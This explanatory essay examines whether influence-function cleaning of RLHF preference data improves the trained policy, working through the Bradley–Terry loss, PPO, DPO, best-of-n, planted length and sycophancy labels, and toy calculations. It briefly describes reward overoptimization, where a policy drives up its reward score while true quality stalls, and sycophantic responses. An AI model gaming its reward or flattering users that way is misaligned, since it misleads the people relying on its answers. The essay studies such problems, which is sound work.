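# Whether attribution-guided cleaning of preference data improves the trained policy

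## From preference pairs to a trained policy

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers collect judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into collecting preferences, training a reward model to predict them, and tuning the language model to score well on that reward model without drifting far from its starting point. The model being tuned is called the policy, and the model it starts from is called the reference policy.

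Some of the judgements are wrong. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how much each training example adds to a model's errors, so developers can use them to find suspect judgements and then delete or reverse them. Such cleaning can make a reward model better at predicting preferences, but it does not necessarily improve the policy's text, which is what users see.

### One wrong label

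Anthropic has published a large set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, searched part of it for labelling errors. In one example they flagged, a user asks whom to call if you are locked out of your car. One response suggests the manufacturer's emergency roadside assistance number. The other recommends an app called Car2Go as the fastest way to get a jump-start, and explains at some length which button to press. The label marks the Car2Go answer as better, even though a jump-start doesn't unlock a car.

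A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that the label marks as preferred, and a response $y_l$ that it marks as rejected. In the locked-car example, $y_w$ is the Car2Go answer. Calling the pair "mislabelled" requires a standard of correctness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual standard, in which each prompt has a stable probability that one response would win under an idealised judging process, and disagreement between raters is noise around that probability. This assumption is easier to accept for the locked car than for prompts where two careful people want different things from an answer.

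The reward model $r(x,y)$ takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually make it from the language model itself, with an extra layer on top that outputs the score. To train it they need a rule connecting scores to preferences, and the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

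$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of two points means a probability of 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded labels:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that this is logistic regression on reward differences. Therefore, the absolute level of a score carries no information.

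The gradient of the loss shows what the Car2Go pair does during training:

$$\nabla \ell = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla r(x,y_w) - \nabla r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Each training step moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the score of the Car2Go answer and lowers the score of the roadside answer. The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is large when the reward model ranks the two answers in the opposite order to the label. If thousands of other pairs have already led the reward model to score the roadside answer two points higher, the weight is 0.88. A correctly labelled pair with a two-point gap in the right direction has a weight of 0.12, so the mislabelled pair has about seven times the weight. Because all responses share the same parameters, the step also slightly raises the scores of responses to other prompts that share the Car2Go answer's distinguishing features, such as its length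 or its confident instructions.

Developers usually summarise a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the two scores are, and it is distorted by errors in the held-out labels. If the Car2Go pair were in the test set, a reward model that scored roadside assistance higher would be marked wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking calibration and downstream behaviour as well as pairwise accuracy.

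### Three routes to a policy

The most common route with an explicit reward model is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected, in steps of limited size. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

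The KL divergence measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average log ratio of $\pi$'s probability to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$'s, taken over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

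The objective has an exact solution, although nobody can compute it directly for a language model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives a sense of how much a scoring error can matter. If bad labels lead the reward model to score the Car2Go answer one point above the roadside answer, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the Car2Go answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ that is a factor of 2.7, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000. The same error in the reward model can be harmless or disastrous depending on a setting that has nothing to do with the data.

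Best-of-n sampling involves no further training. The reference policy draws $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so multiplying all the rewards by ten would change nothing. Increasing $n$ has roughly the same effect as decreasing $\beta$, since it raises the reward but moves the output further from the reference policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes this connection precise for a randomised variant, which has ordinary best-of-n as a limiting case. The variant's output distribution approaches the optimal policy above as $n$ grows, with a KL gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If one of sixteen draws resembles the Car2Go answer and the reward model overrates it enough to rank it first, the user gets that draw even if the other fifteen are sensible.

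Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, and the reference policy:

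$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the preference pairs. The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward, and the expression inside the brackets is the implicit reward margin of the pair. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every margin is zero.

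DPO trains the policy directly on the Car2Go label. The gradient from this pair increases the probability of the Car2Go answer relative to the roadside answer, most strongly when the implicit reward ranks the roadside answer higher. Because there is no separate reward model to average out the mistake across many pairs, any averaging has to happen in the policy's own parameters.

### The influence score

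Deleting the Car2Go pair and training again would show exactly how much harm it does. Min and colleagues used training sets of 15,000 pairs, so testing every pair this way would take 15,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an older statistical shortcut to machine learning. The shortcut replaces the retraining with a derivative.

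Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ pairs. Now give one pair $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient must be zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

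Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Hence the parameters move by $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ per unit of extra weight. The chain rule turns this movement into a change in the loss $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ on a chosen validation set:

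$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence score. A positive score means that giving the pair more weight would raise the validation loss, so the pair is harmful. Deleting the pair means setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in validation loss is $-I(z)/n$. Min and colleagues use the same sign convention. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the minus sign, so its high scores mark helpful pairs.

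The training-pair gradient $\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ gives the direction and strength of the pair's push on the parameters. As the Bradley–Terry gradient showed, the push is strongest when the reward model ranks the pair against its label. The inverse Hessian corrects for the rest of the data. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points. One more pair hardly moves a parameter that many pairs already constrain, but the same push moves a parameter further when few pairs constrain it. The validation gradient shows which parameter changes would increase the validation loss.

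Suppose a toy reward model has two parameters, one rewarding detail and the other relevance, with fitted values 0.5 and 1.5. The Car2Go answer has one unit more detail and one unit less relevance than the roadside answer, so it scores one point lower, and the gradient of its mislabelled pair is $(-0.73,\ 0.73)$. If the preferred answer in every validation pair is less detailed and more relevant by the same amounts, the validation gradient is $(0.27,\ -0.27)$. With an inverse Hessian that has 5 and 10 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the influence score is about 2.9, which is positive, as it should be for a mislabelled pair. Dividing the score by 15,000 pairs gives the predicted drop in validation loss from deleting this one pair. That drop is 0.0002, too small for any experiment to detect, so cleaning has to work by removing many such pairs together.

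Flipping a pair's label is a bigger intervention than deleting the pair. Koh and Liang treat a changed label as moving weight from the old example to the new one, so for the Bradley–Terry loss, the predicted drop in validation loss from a flip equals the drop from deletion divided by $\sigma(-\Delta)$. In the toy example, the predicted drop from flipping is 1.4 times the drop from deletion. For a pair that the reward model already ranks as labelled, with $\Delta = 2$, the factor is 8.4. If the score is wrong about such a pair, flipping it does correspondingly more damage than deleting it.

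Whether a preference pair looks useful depends on the validation set. Min and colleagues found the Car2Go pair using a validation set whose preferred answers were both helpful and short. If the preferred answers had been long, the same pair might well have looked useful.

The calculation is much harder for large models because the Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. Min and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, yet each gradient still had 42 million entries, which implies a Hessian with nearly two quadrillion entries. They used an approximation that replaces the matrix inversion with products between gradients, and they compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead approximated the Hessian layer by layer, which let them study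 models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that neither assumption usually holds for a neural network. The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix, and add a small positive constant (damping) to its diagonal, which guarantees an inverse.

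The remedy changes what the score measures. On a small image classifier with 2,616 parameters, Koh and Liang deleted training points one at a time, trained further, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. Grosse and colleagues report that the scores match actual retraining poorly for modern networks. Following *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022), they interpret the score more locally, as an estimate of how the model would respond to a change in one example's weight if its parameters and outputs had to stay close to their current values. Cleaning a tenth of a dataset and retraining from scratch is not a local change. The scores may still rank pairs usefully, but experiments have to show that they do.

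### From validation loss to generated text

Even a perfect influence score would predict only a change in validation loss. For several reasons, a lower validation loss may not lead to better generated text.

Loss can fall without any gain in accuracy. If the gap on a correctly ranked pair grows from 0.5 to 1.5, its loss drops from 0.47 to 0.20 but the ranking stays the same. Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of responses, most of which the tuned policy would never produce. PPO trains the policy toward responses with high scores, and these may be unlike any in the validation set. DPO computes the score from the policy's own parameters, so it needs no separate reward model, but its validation loss still depends on the probabilities of responses already in the dataset rather than on new responses sampled from the policy.

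A direct test would therefore have to train at least three policies, all from the same reference policy and by the same method: one on the full preference data, one on the cleaned data, and one on the full data minus as many randomly chosen pairs as the cleaning removed. If the method uses a reward model, a separate one would be trained on each dataset.

The randomly reduced set controls for the effects of removing data, regardless of which pairs are removed. A smaller dataset means fewer training steps if the number of passes stays fixed, and sometimes less overfitting. If the cleaned policy beats the full-data policy but only ties with the randomly reduced one, the influence scores have contributed nothing. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used this control for reward models. They also retrained from the original checkpoint with identical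 settings and measured accuracy on test pairs that weren't used in the scoring. They trained no policy, so their design tests the effect of cleaning only on the reward model. When cleaning flips labels instead of deleting pairs, the dataset stays the same size, so the full-data policy already serves as the size-matched control.

Each policy also needs its own tuned KL penalty, because cleaning can change the scale of the rewards as well as their order. Suppose the better response in a pair truly wins 95% of the time, a reward gap of 2.9 points. If a random fifth of the labels are reversed, it appears to win only 77% of the time, and the fitted gap shrinks to 1.2. The ranking is the same, so accuracy may not change. But the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so at a fixed $\beta$ the cleaned reward model would push the policy about 2.4 times as hard on this pair. That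 could look like a benefit of cleaning when a smaller $\beta$ on the original data would have had the same effect. It could also hide a real benefit by causing overoptimization, where the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A fair comparison uses each policy's best setting, chosen on prompts outside the final test, or compares whole curves of quality against KL divergence. The setting to vary is $n$ for best-of-n and the $\beta$ in the loss for DPO.

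The final judge must have played no part in the cleaning, which rules out the reward models and the people or model that labelled the validation set. If the validation set favours short answers, cleaning will tend to produce a policy that writes short answers, and a judge with the same preference will rate that policy higher whether or not its answers are better. Suitable judges include human raters working to a separate standard, a strong model with no role in choosing the data, and objective checks where the task has them. The test also needs enough prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one policy's response. With 500 prompts and two equally good policies, chance alone can move it by more than four percentage points in either direction. Training also varies from run to run, so a gain of a few points from a single run on each dataset would be weak evidence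 that cleaning helped.

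## Influence-guided cleaning and reward-model accuracy

Two experiments from 2025 provide the main evidence that influence scores can improve a reward model. Min and colleagues planted biased labels in a set of real preferences, searched for them with influence scores, flipped the labels of the flagged pairs and retrained. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias planted no biased labels, and removed the flagged pairs instead of flipping them. Neither team trained a policy, so the experiments test only whether cleaner data makes a reward model predict preferences better. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Min and colleagues gained 14 points of accuracy on one kind of validation pair but only about two points overall, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias gained at most 1.5 points, which could be chance.

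### Planted errors

Min and colleagues built two training sets of 15,000 pairs each from the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's data. For the first, they took a fifth of the pairs and made every label favour the longer response. Most of those labels already did, so only 984 (6.56% of the set) changed. For the second, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the responses for sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy. The team then flipped about 626 labels (4.17% of the set) to favour the more sycophantic response. The flipped labels give the team known errors to check a cleaning method against, but Anthropic's original labels contain mistakes too.

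They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-3-8B into a reward model on each set and scored every training pair. For length bias, the validation set was the "Concise" set, 2,629 held-out pairs in which the preferred response is shorter. For sycophancy, it was 171 pairs in which the preferred response is less sycophantic.

### Influence scores from dot products

To avoid inverting the Hessian, they used a method that Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DataInf*. Write $g_i$ for the loss gradient of training pair $i$ and $v$ for the gradient of the validation loss. For a loss like Bradley–Terry's, the average of the matrices $g_i g_i^\top$ can stand in for the Hessian. DataInf adds damping $\lambda$ and then swaps the order of two operations, so that it averages many inverses instead of inverting one average:

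$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}.$$

Each matrix on the right has a simple inverse, and the influence score of pair $k$ becomes

$$I(z_k) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(v^\top g_i)(g_i^\top g_k)}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2} - v^\top g_k\right),$$

which the method works out for each layer and then adds up. Only dot products between gradients remain. The last term is plain gradient similarity: a pair whose gradient points against the validation gradient gets a positive, harmful score. The sum before it shrinks the score where the two gradients overlap in directions that many other pairs share.

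The swap is an approximation. Take a model with one parameter, $\lambda = 1$, and two pairs whose squared gradients are 1 and 9. The correct inverse is 1/6, or 0.17, while DataInf gives the average of 1/2 and 1/10, which is 0.30. The size of this error differs from one direction to another, so it can change the ranking of pairs. Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with the exact formula on RoBERTa, a language model small enough for the exact calculation. On one dataset, with the smallest number of trainable weights they tried, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact scores, compared with 0.50 for gradient similarity alone. DataInf's correlation generally fell as they trained more weights.

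A rough estimate of influence can still detect label errors well. When Kwon and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four text-classification datasets, their approximation, DataInf, detected the flipped labels about as well as the exact formula did, and sometimes better. They point out that a correctly labelled but ambiguous example can also have a large influence, so even a perfectly accurate influence score would flag some good data.

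Storage is the other obstacle, because uncompressed gradients for 100,000 pairs would fill 15.6 terabytes. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient by shuffling its entries, multiplying each entry by a random sign, and adding up the results within 65,536 bins, using the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. The dot product of two compressed gradients equals the original dot product on average, because the cross terms have random signs and tend to cancel. This cut storage to 24.4 gigabytes and made the whole calculation about 2.5 times as fast, with almost no effect on detection.

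### How many flagged pairs are bad

Min and colleagues used influence scores to detect planted errors in preference data, and report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.800 for length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error has a higher influence score than a randomly chosen untouched pair, so a useless detector has an AUC of 0.5. Other scores, such as the reward model's own confidence in each label, reached about 0.6. The influence detector also beat GPT-4o, which the team had asked to pick the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence detector's hit rate was 5.3% higher for length bias and 14.8% higher for sycophancy.

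An AUC of 0.8 is less useful than it sounds when errors are rare. At the threshold that catches 80% of the planted length errors, the true negative rate is 0.664, so the detector flags 33.6% of the untouched pairs. For sycophancy, the true negative rate is 0.489. In a training set of 15,000 pairs, these rates work out as follows.

| | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 984 | 626 |
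| Planted errors flagged | 787 | 500 |
| Untouched pairs flagged | 4,709 | 7,345 |
| Share of the dataset flagged | 37% | 52% |
| Planted errors as a share of flagged pairs | 14% | 6% |

Flipping every flagged pair in the length experiment would restore 787 labels to their original state but alter 4,709 others. The number of altered labels would rise from 984 to 4,906, about a third of the dataset. Deleting the flagged pairs would do less damage, but it would remove about six untouched pairs for every planted error.

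Pairs flagged under a stricter threshold are more likely to be mislabeled. Min and colleagues tested the strict end on Anthropic's original labels, with no errors planted, by taking the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores. Four annotators, two of them co-authors, chose the more helpful response in each pair without seeing the recorded label. For length bias, they disagreed with the label on 47 pairs, agreed on 38 and called 15 a tie. Among 100 random pairs, they disagreed on 13. For sycophancy, they disagreed on 55 of the flagged pairs and 33 of the random ones.

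The scores identify real labeling mistakes at well above the background rate. But in the length experiment, flipping all 100 of these pairs, the top 0.7% of the dataset, would correct 47 labels and make 38 correct labels wrong, a net gain of nine. Removal looks safer on these numbers, since it would discard those 38 correct labels rather than make them wrong.

"Mislabelled" here means that a second group of people disagreed with the first, which happens often with this data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants who judged pairs from the same source agreed with the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time. Comparing flagged pairs with random pairs is therefore more informative than either count alone.

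### Retraining on flipped labels

Min and colleagues then flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained the reward model. They tried flipping 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times as many pairs as they had planted errors. They tested each reward model on the Concise set and on the "Verbose" set, the other 3,492 held-out pairs, in which the preferred response is longer. The last column below averages the two results, weighted by set size.

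| Training labels | Concise accuracy | Verbose accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted length bias | 49.9% | 44.9% | 47.1% |
| 3.28% of pairs flipped | 54.5% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| 6.56% of pairs flipped | 59.4% | 40.8% | 48.8% |
| 9.84% of pairs flipped | 64.1% | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| Original labels | 58.5% | 41.8% | 49.0% |

The main result is a 14.2-point rise in accuracy on the Concise set, but accuracy on the Verbose set fell by 6.9 points over the same range. Because the Verbose set is larger, these changes amount to about 373 more Concise pairs right and 240 more Verbose pairs wrong. The net gain is 133 pairs out of 6,121, or about two points, so most of the change was in the reward model's preference about response length.

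The gain on the Concise set was also measured on the same 2,629 pairs used to compute the influence scores. The method chose which labels to flip by estimating which flips would lower the loss on those pairs, so part of the improvement is expected. A separate test set of concise answers would have shown how much of the gain extends to new pairs.

Repairing the planted errors can't be the whole explanation either. The detector's average precision, which is the share of flagged pairs that are planted errors averaged over thresholds from strict to loose, was 0.237. If precision falls as the threshold loosens, then fewer than half of the 984 flips in the third row undid a planted error. Yet accuracy on the Concise set was slightly higher than with the original labels, which contain no planted errors, so the other flips must have contributed. Min and colleagues suggest that these flips corrected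 length bias already present in Anthropic's data, and the human check gives this some support. However, flipping good labels in favour of short answers would also raise accuracy on the Concise set, while lowering it on the Verbose set.

The absolute accuracies are strangely low. Every combined figure is below the 50% expected from random guessing, and a reward model trained to favour long answers scored only 44.9% on the Verbose set, where it should have done well. Wu trained a much smaller reward model on data from the same source, and its accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% of the labels swapped at random. The differences between the rows may still mean something, but these were not good reward models.

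The sycophancy results are more encouraging, though the test sets are small. Flipping 6.26% of the pairs raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on the 171 pairs in which the preferred response is less sycophantic, but lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on the 150 pairs in which it is more sycophantic. Combined accuracy rose from 64.2% to 70.1%, a net gain of 19 pairs out of 321. Here too, the influence scores were computed using the same set on which accuracy rose.

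### The choice of validation set

Min and colleagues repeated the search for length bias with the same training pairs and reward model, but used the Verbose validation set instead of the Concise set. The AUC dropped from 0.800 to 0.202. Reversing the second ranking would give an AUC of 0.798, almost the same as the first. The influence scores mostly reflected whether the validation set favored shorter or longer responses, so the planted errors tended to look harmful with the Concise set and helpful with the Verbose set. With all 6,121 validation pairs, the detector beat chance but did worse than with the Concise set alone.

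The validation pairs also need to resemble the training data. The AUC fell to 0.620 when the team used 145 pairs with short preferred responses from HelpSteer2, a preference dataset with more varied prompts and responses from a newer model. Size mattered much less, since about 50 well-chosen pairs worked nearly as well as the full Concise set. That makes the method easy to set up, but its results depend heavily on who picks the 50 pairs. A developer who wrongly believes that users want short answers will get a list of supposed errors that confirms the belief.

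Influence scores can also fail to find rare examples. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mixed 20 harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and used influence scores to trace a harmful response back to them. On Llama-2-7B, DataInf ranked a harmful example as the most influential 92.5% of the time when half the data was harmful, but only 7.3% of the time when the harmful share was 8%. A simpler method, comparing the model's internal representations of the examples, succeeded 97.7% of the time.

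DataInf did much better in the experiment with planted labels, although the share of bad data was similar. This is probably because the tasks differ. Li and colleagues traced one response at a time, whereas the planted-label experiment averaged thousands of gradients from the Concise set. Those gradients point in the same direction on length, and the planted errors all point in the opposite direction. Unrelated mistakes would be harder to find.

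### Removing pairs

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used TL;DR, a collection of human comparisons between summaries. To save computation, they dropped the original texts and kept only the roughly 8,500 pairs with at least one short summary. Their reward model, built on the one-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2-1B, could therefore learn which summaries read well but could not check their accuracy.

For each of 100 validation pairs, they solved $(H + \lambda I)\,x = v$, where $H$ is the Hessian, with the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. Each step needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which avoids storing or inverting the matrix. They estimated that product from a fresh batch of 20 training pairs at every step. This adds noise to the scores because the conjugate gradient method assumes that the matrix stays the same throughout.

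They averaged each training pair's influence score over the validation pairs, removed the most harmful pairs and retrained. They compared this with their random-removal control and with removing the pairs ranked most harmful by gradient similarity. Removing 10% of the data by influence score worked best, raising accuracy by 1.5 points over training on all the data and beating both alternatives. Removing pairs by gradient similarity did about as well as removing them at random.

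Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report that the 1.5-point gain over the full dataset isn't statistically significant on their 1,000 test pairs, but the test is too small to settle whether the gain is real. If two reward models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, a 1.5-point difference needs about 3,400 test pairs to be statistically significant, even ignoring variation between training runs. The 1.5 points is also the best result from several removal fractions, and choosing the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the gain.

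Influence scores and gradient similarity mostly picked out the same pairs as the most harmful, yet removing the pairs chosen by influence scores helped, while removing those chosen by gradient similarity did no better than chance. Either the few pairs on which the lists differ matter a great deal, or the difference in results is noise. Gradient similarity, the simpler method, was better at identifying helpful pairs. Removing the 30% it ranked as most helpful reduced the reward model to guessing, while removing the 30% with the most helpful influence scores left accuracy at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that the Hessian matters for recognising harmful pairs but not helpful ones, though one small dataset is weak evidence for this.

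In 2026, Driss, Frick and colleagues came closest to a replication in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, removing pairs from a much larger dataset. They started with 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers, and scored each pair by its effect on a target set of 6,796 maths, science and coding preferences. They repeated the remaining pairs until the dataset regained its original size, so that every reward model trained for the same number of steps.

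Removing the worst 10% of pairs by influence score gave a loss of 0.627 on separate test pairs, compared with roughly 0.66 to 0.68 for training on all the pairs. A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693. TRAK, a related attribution method that compresses gradients before correcting for curvature, did slightly better, at 0.619. But keeping only the best 10% by influence score raised the loss to 1.764. The share of pairs favouring the shorter response had risen from 40% to 57%, and Driss and colleagues think the reward model may have learned to use length as a shortcut.

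This is better evidence than the 1.5 points on TL;DR, because the test set is larger and the gain is clearer. But each result comes from a single training run, and the measure is loss rather than accuracy. The target set also covers different subjects from most of the training data, so some of the removed pairs may have been good judgements about poetry or travel. Driss and colleagues got an even lower loss, 0.578, by keeping every pair and learning a weight for each.

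### How much accuracy there is to gain

Cleaning may have little room to improve accuracy. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's data after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, so a detector that found and repaired every one of those errors would gain only 0.9 points. Random errors largely cancel out, because mistaken labels that favour long answers are offset by others that favour short ones. Planted length bias doesn't cancel out, but restoring all 984 labels still raised combined accuracy by only 1.9 points.

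The size of the score gaps is more sensitive to wrong labels. In Wu's experiment, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses had halved by 16% wrong labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and by 33% for one with two billion. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps removed nearly everything the reward model had learned, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is a problem for influence-based cleaning, which tends to find errors on clear-cut pairs, where the reward model confidently disagrees with the label, rather than on close calls.

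In a second experiment by Min and colleagues, labels improved much more than reward-model accuracy did. They simulated an expert and a non-expert who both judged responses from HelpSteer2 by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but with different weights. The non-expert labelled 8,218 training pairs and agreed with the expert on about 73% of them. They used influence scores based on 432 expert-labelled pairs to divide the non-expert's pairs into a better and a worse half, then used a simple classifier to find new weights that best separated the two halves. With the new weights, the non-expert's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 points, and the reward model's accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

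## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Cleaning can make a reward model more accurate without improving the policy, and sometimes the policy gets worse. Policy training depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy doesn't measure, and on the scores of the policy's own responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that good predictions on existing pairs don't guarantee good behaviour on the responses that optimization leads the policy to produce. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a paper on choosing which comparisons to label, lists the effect of reward-model performance on the final policy as an open question. Other studies have partly answered it by testing the link from reward model to policy, but none of them trains a language model on data cleaned with influence scores.

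### The effect of one pair on the policy

An influence score predicts how a training pair changes the validation loss. The same method can predict how the pair changes the policy's true reward if training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. The derivation combines standard results, but Min et al. and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used only the validation-loss version.

Let $r_\theta$ be the reward model, $r^*$ the true reward, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy that is optimal for $r_\theta$. By the earlier formula, its probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta)$. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the reward model's parameters gives

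$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla r_\theta(x,y')\big]\Big).$$

The subtracted average comes from the normalizing term $Z(x)$. It reflects the fact that raising every response's score by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged. The policy's expected true reward is $V(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r^*(x,y)]$. Its gradient is the average of $r^*$ times the expression above, which is a covariance:

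$$\nabla V = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r^*(x,y),\, \nabla r_\theta(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

A small change to one of the reward model's parameters improves the policy if it raises the scores of the policy's better responses relative to its worse ones. Changing the scores of responses that the policy never generates has no effect.

Extra weight on a pair $z$ moves the parameters by $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$ per unit of weight, as before. Multiplying this shift by $\nabla V$ gives the change in true reward. Reversing the sign, so that positive scores again mark harmful pairs, gives a policy-level influence score:

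$$I_V(z) = \nabla V(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

Deleting the pair should change the policy's true reward by $I_V(z)/n$. The validation-loss score has the same form, with $-\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}$ in place of $\nabla V$. Because a covariance equals half the average product of the differences between two independent draws, both vectors are weighted averages of gradient differences:

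$$-\nabla L_{\mathrm{val}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{val}}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

$$\nabla V = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x;\;y,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big)\big(\nabla r_\theta(x,y) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y')\big)\Big].$$

The validation vector uses responses from the validation set and gives the most weight to pairs the reward model misranks. The policy vector uses the policy's own responses and gives the most weight to pairs that differ greatly in true quality. The two scores can rank training pairs differently unless the vectors point in the same direction.

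The toy reward model from the Car2Go example shows how much the rankings can differ. It has one parameter for detail and one for relevance, and the preferred answers in its validation set are less detailed and more relevant. Suppose that the policy already writes relevant answers, so its responses to a prompt differ only in detail, which has a variance of one, and that each extra unit of detail adds one point of true reward. At $\beta = 1$ the policy vector is then $(1, 0)$. We can compare the Car2Go pair with a second pair, whose label favours the less detailed of two equally relevant answers.

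| Training pair | Validation-loss score | Policy-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Car2Go pair | 2.9 (harmful) | −3.7 (helpful) |
| Pair favouring less detail | −0.8 (helpful) | 3.1 (harmful) |

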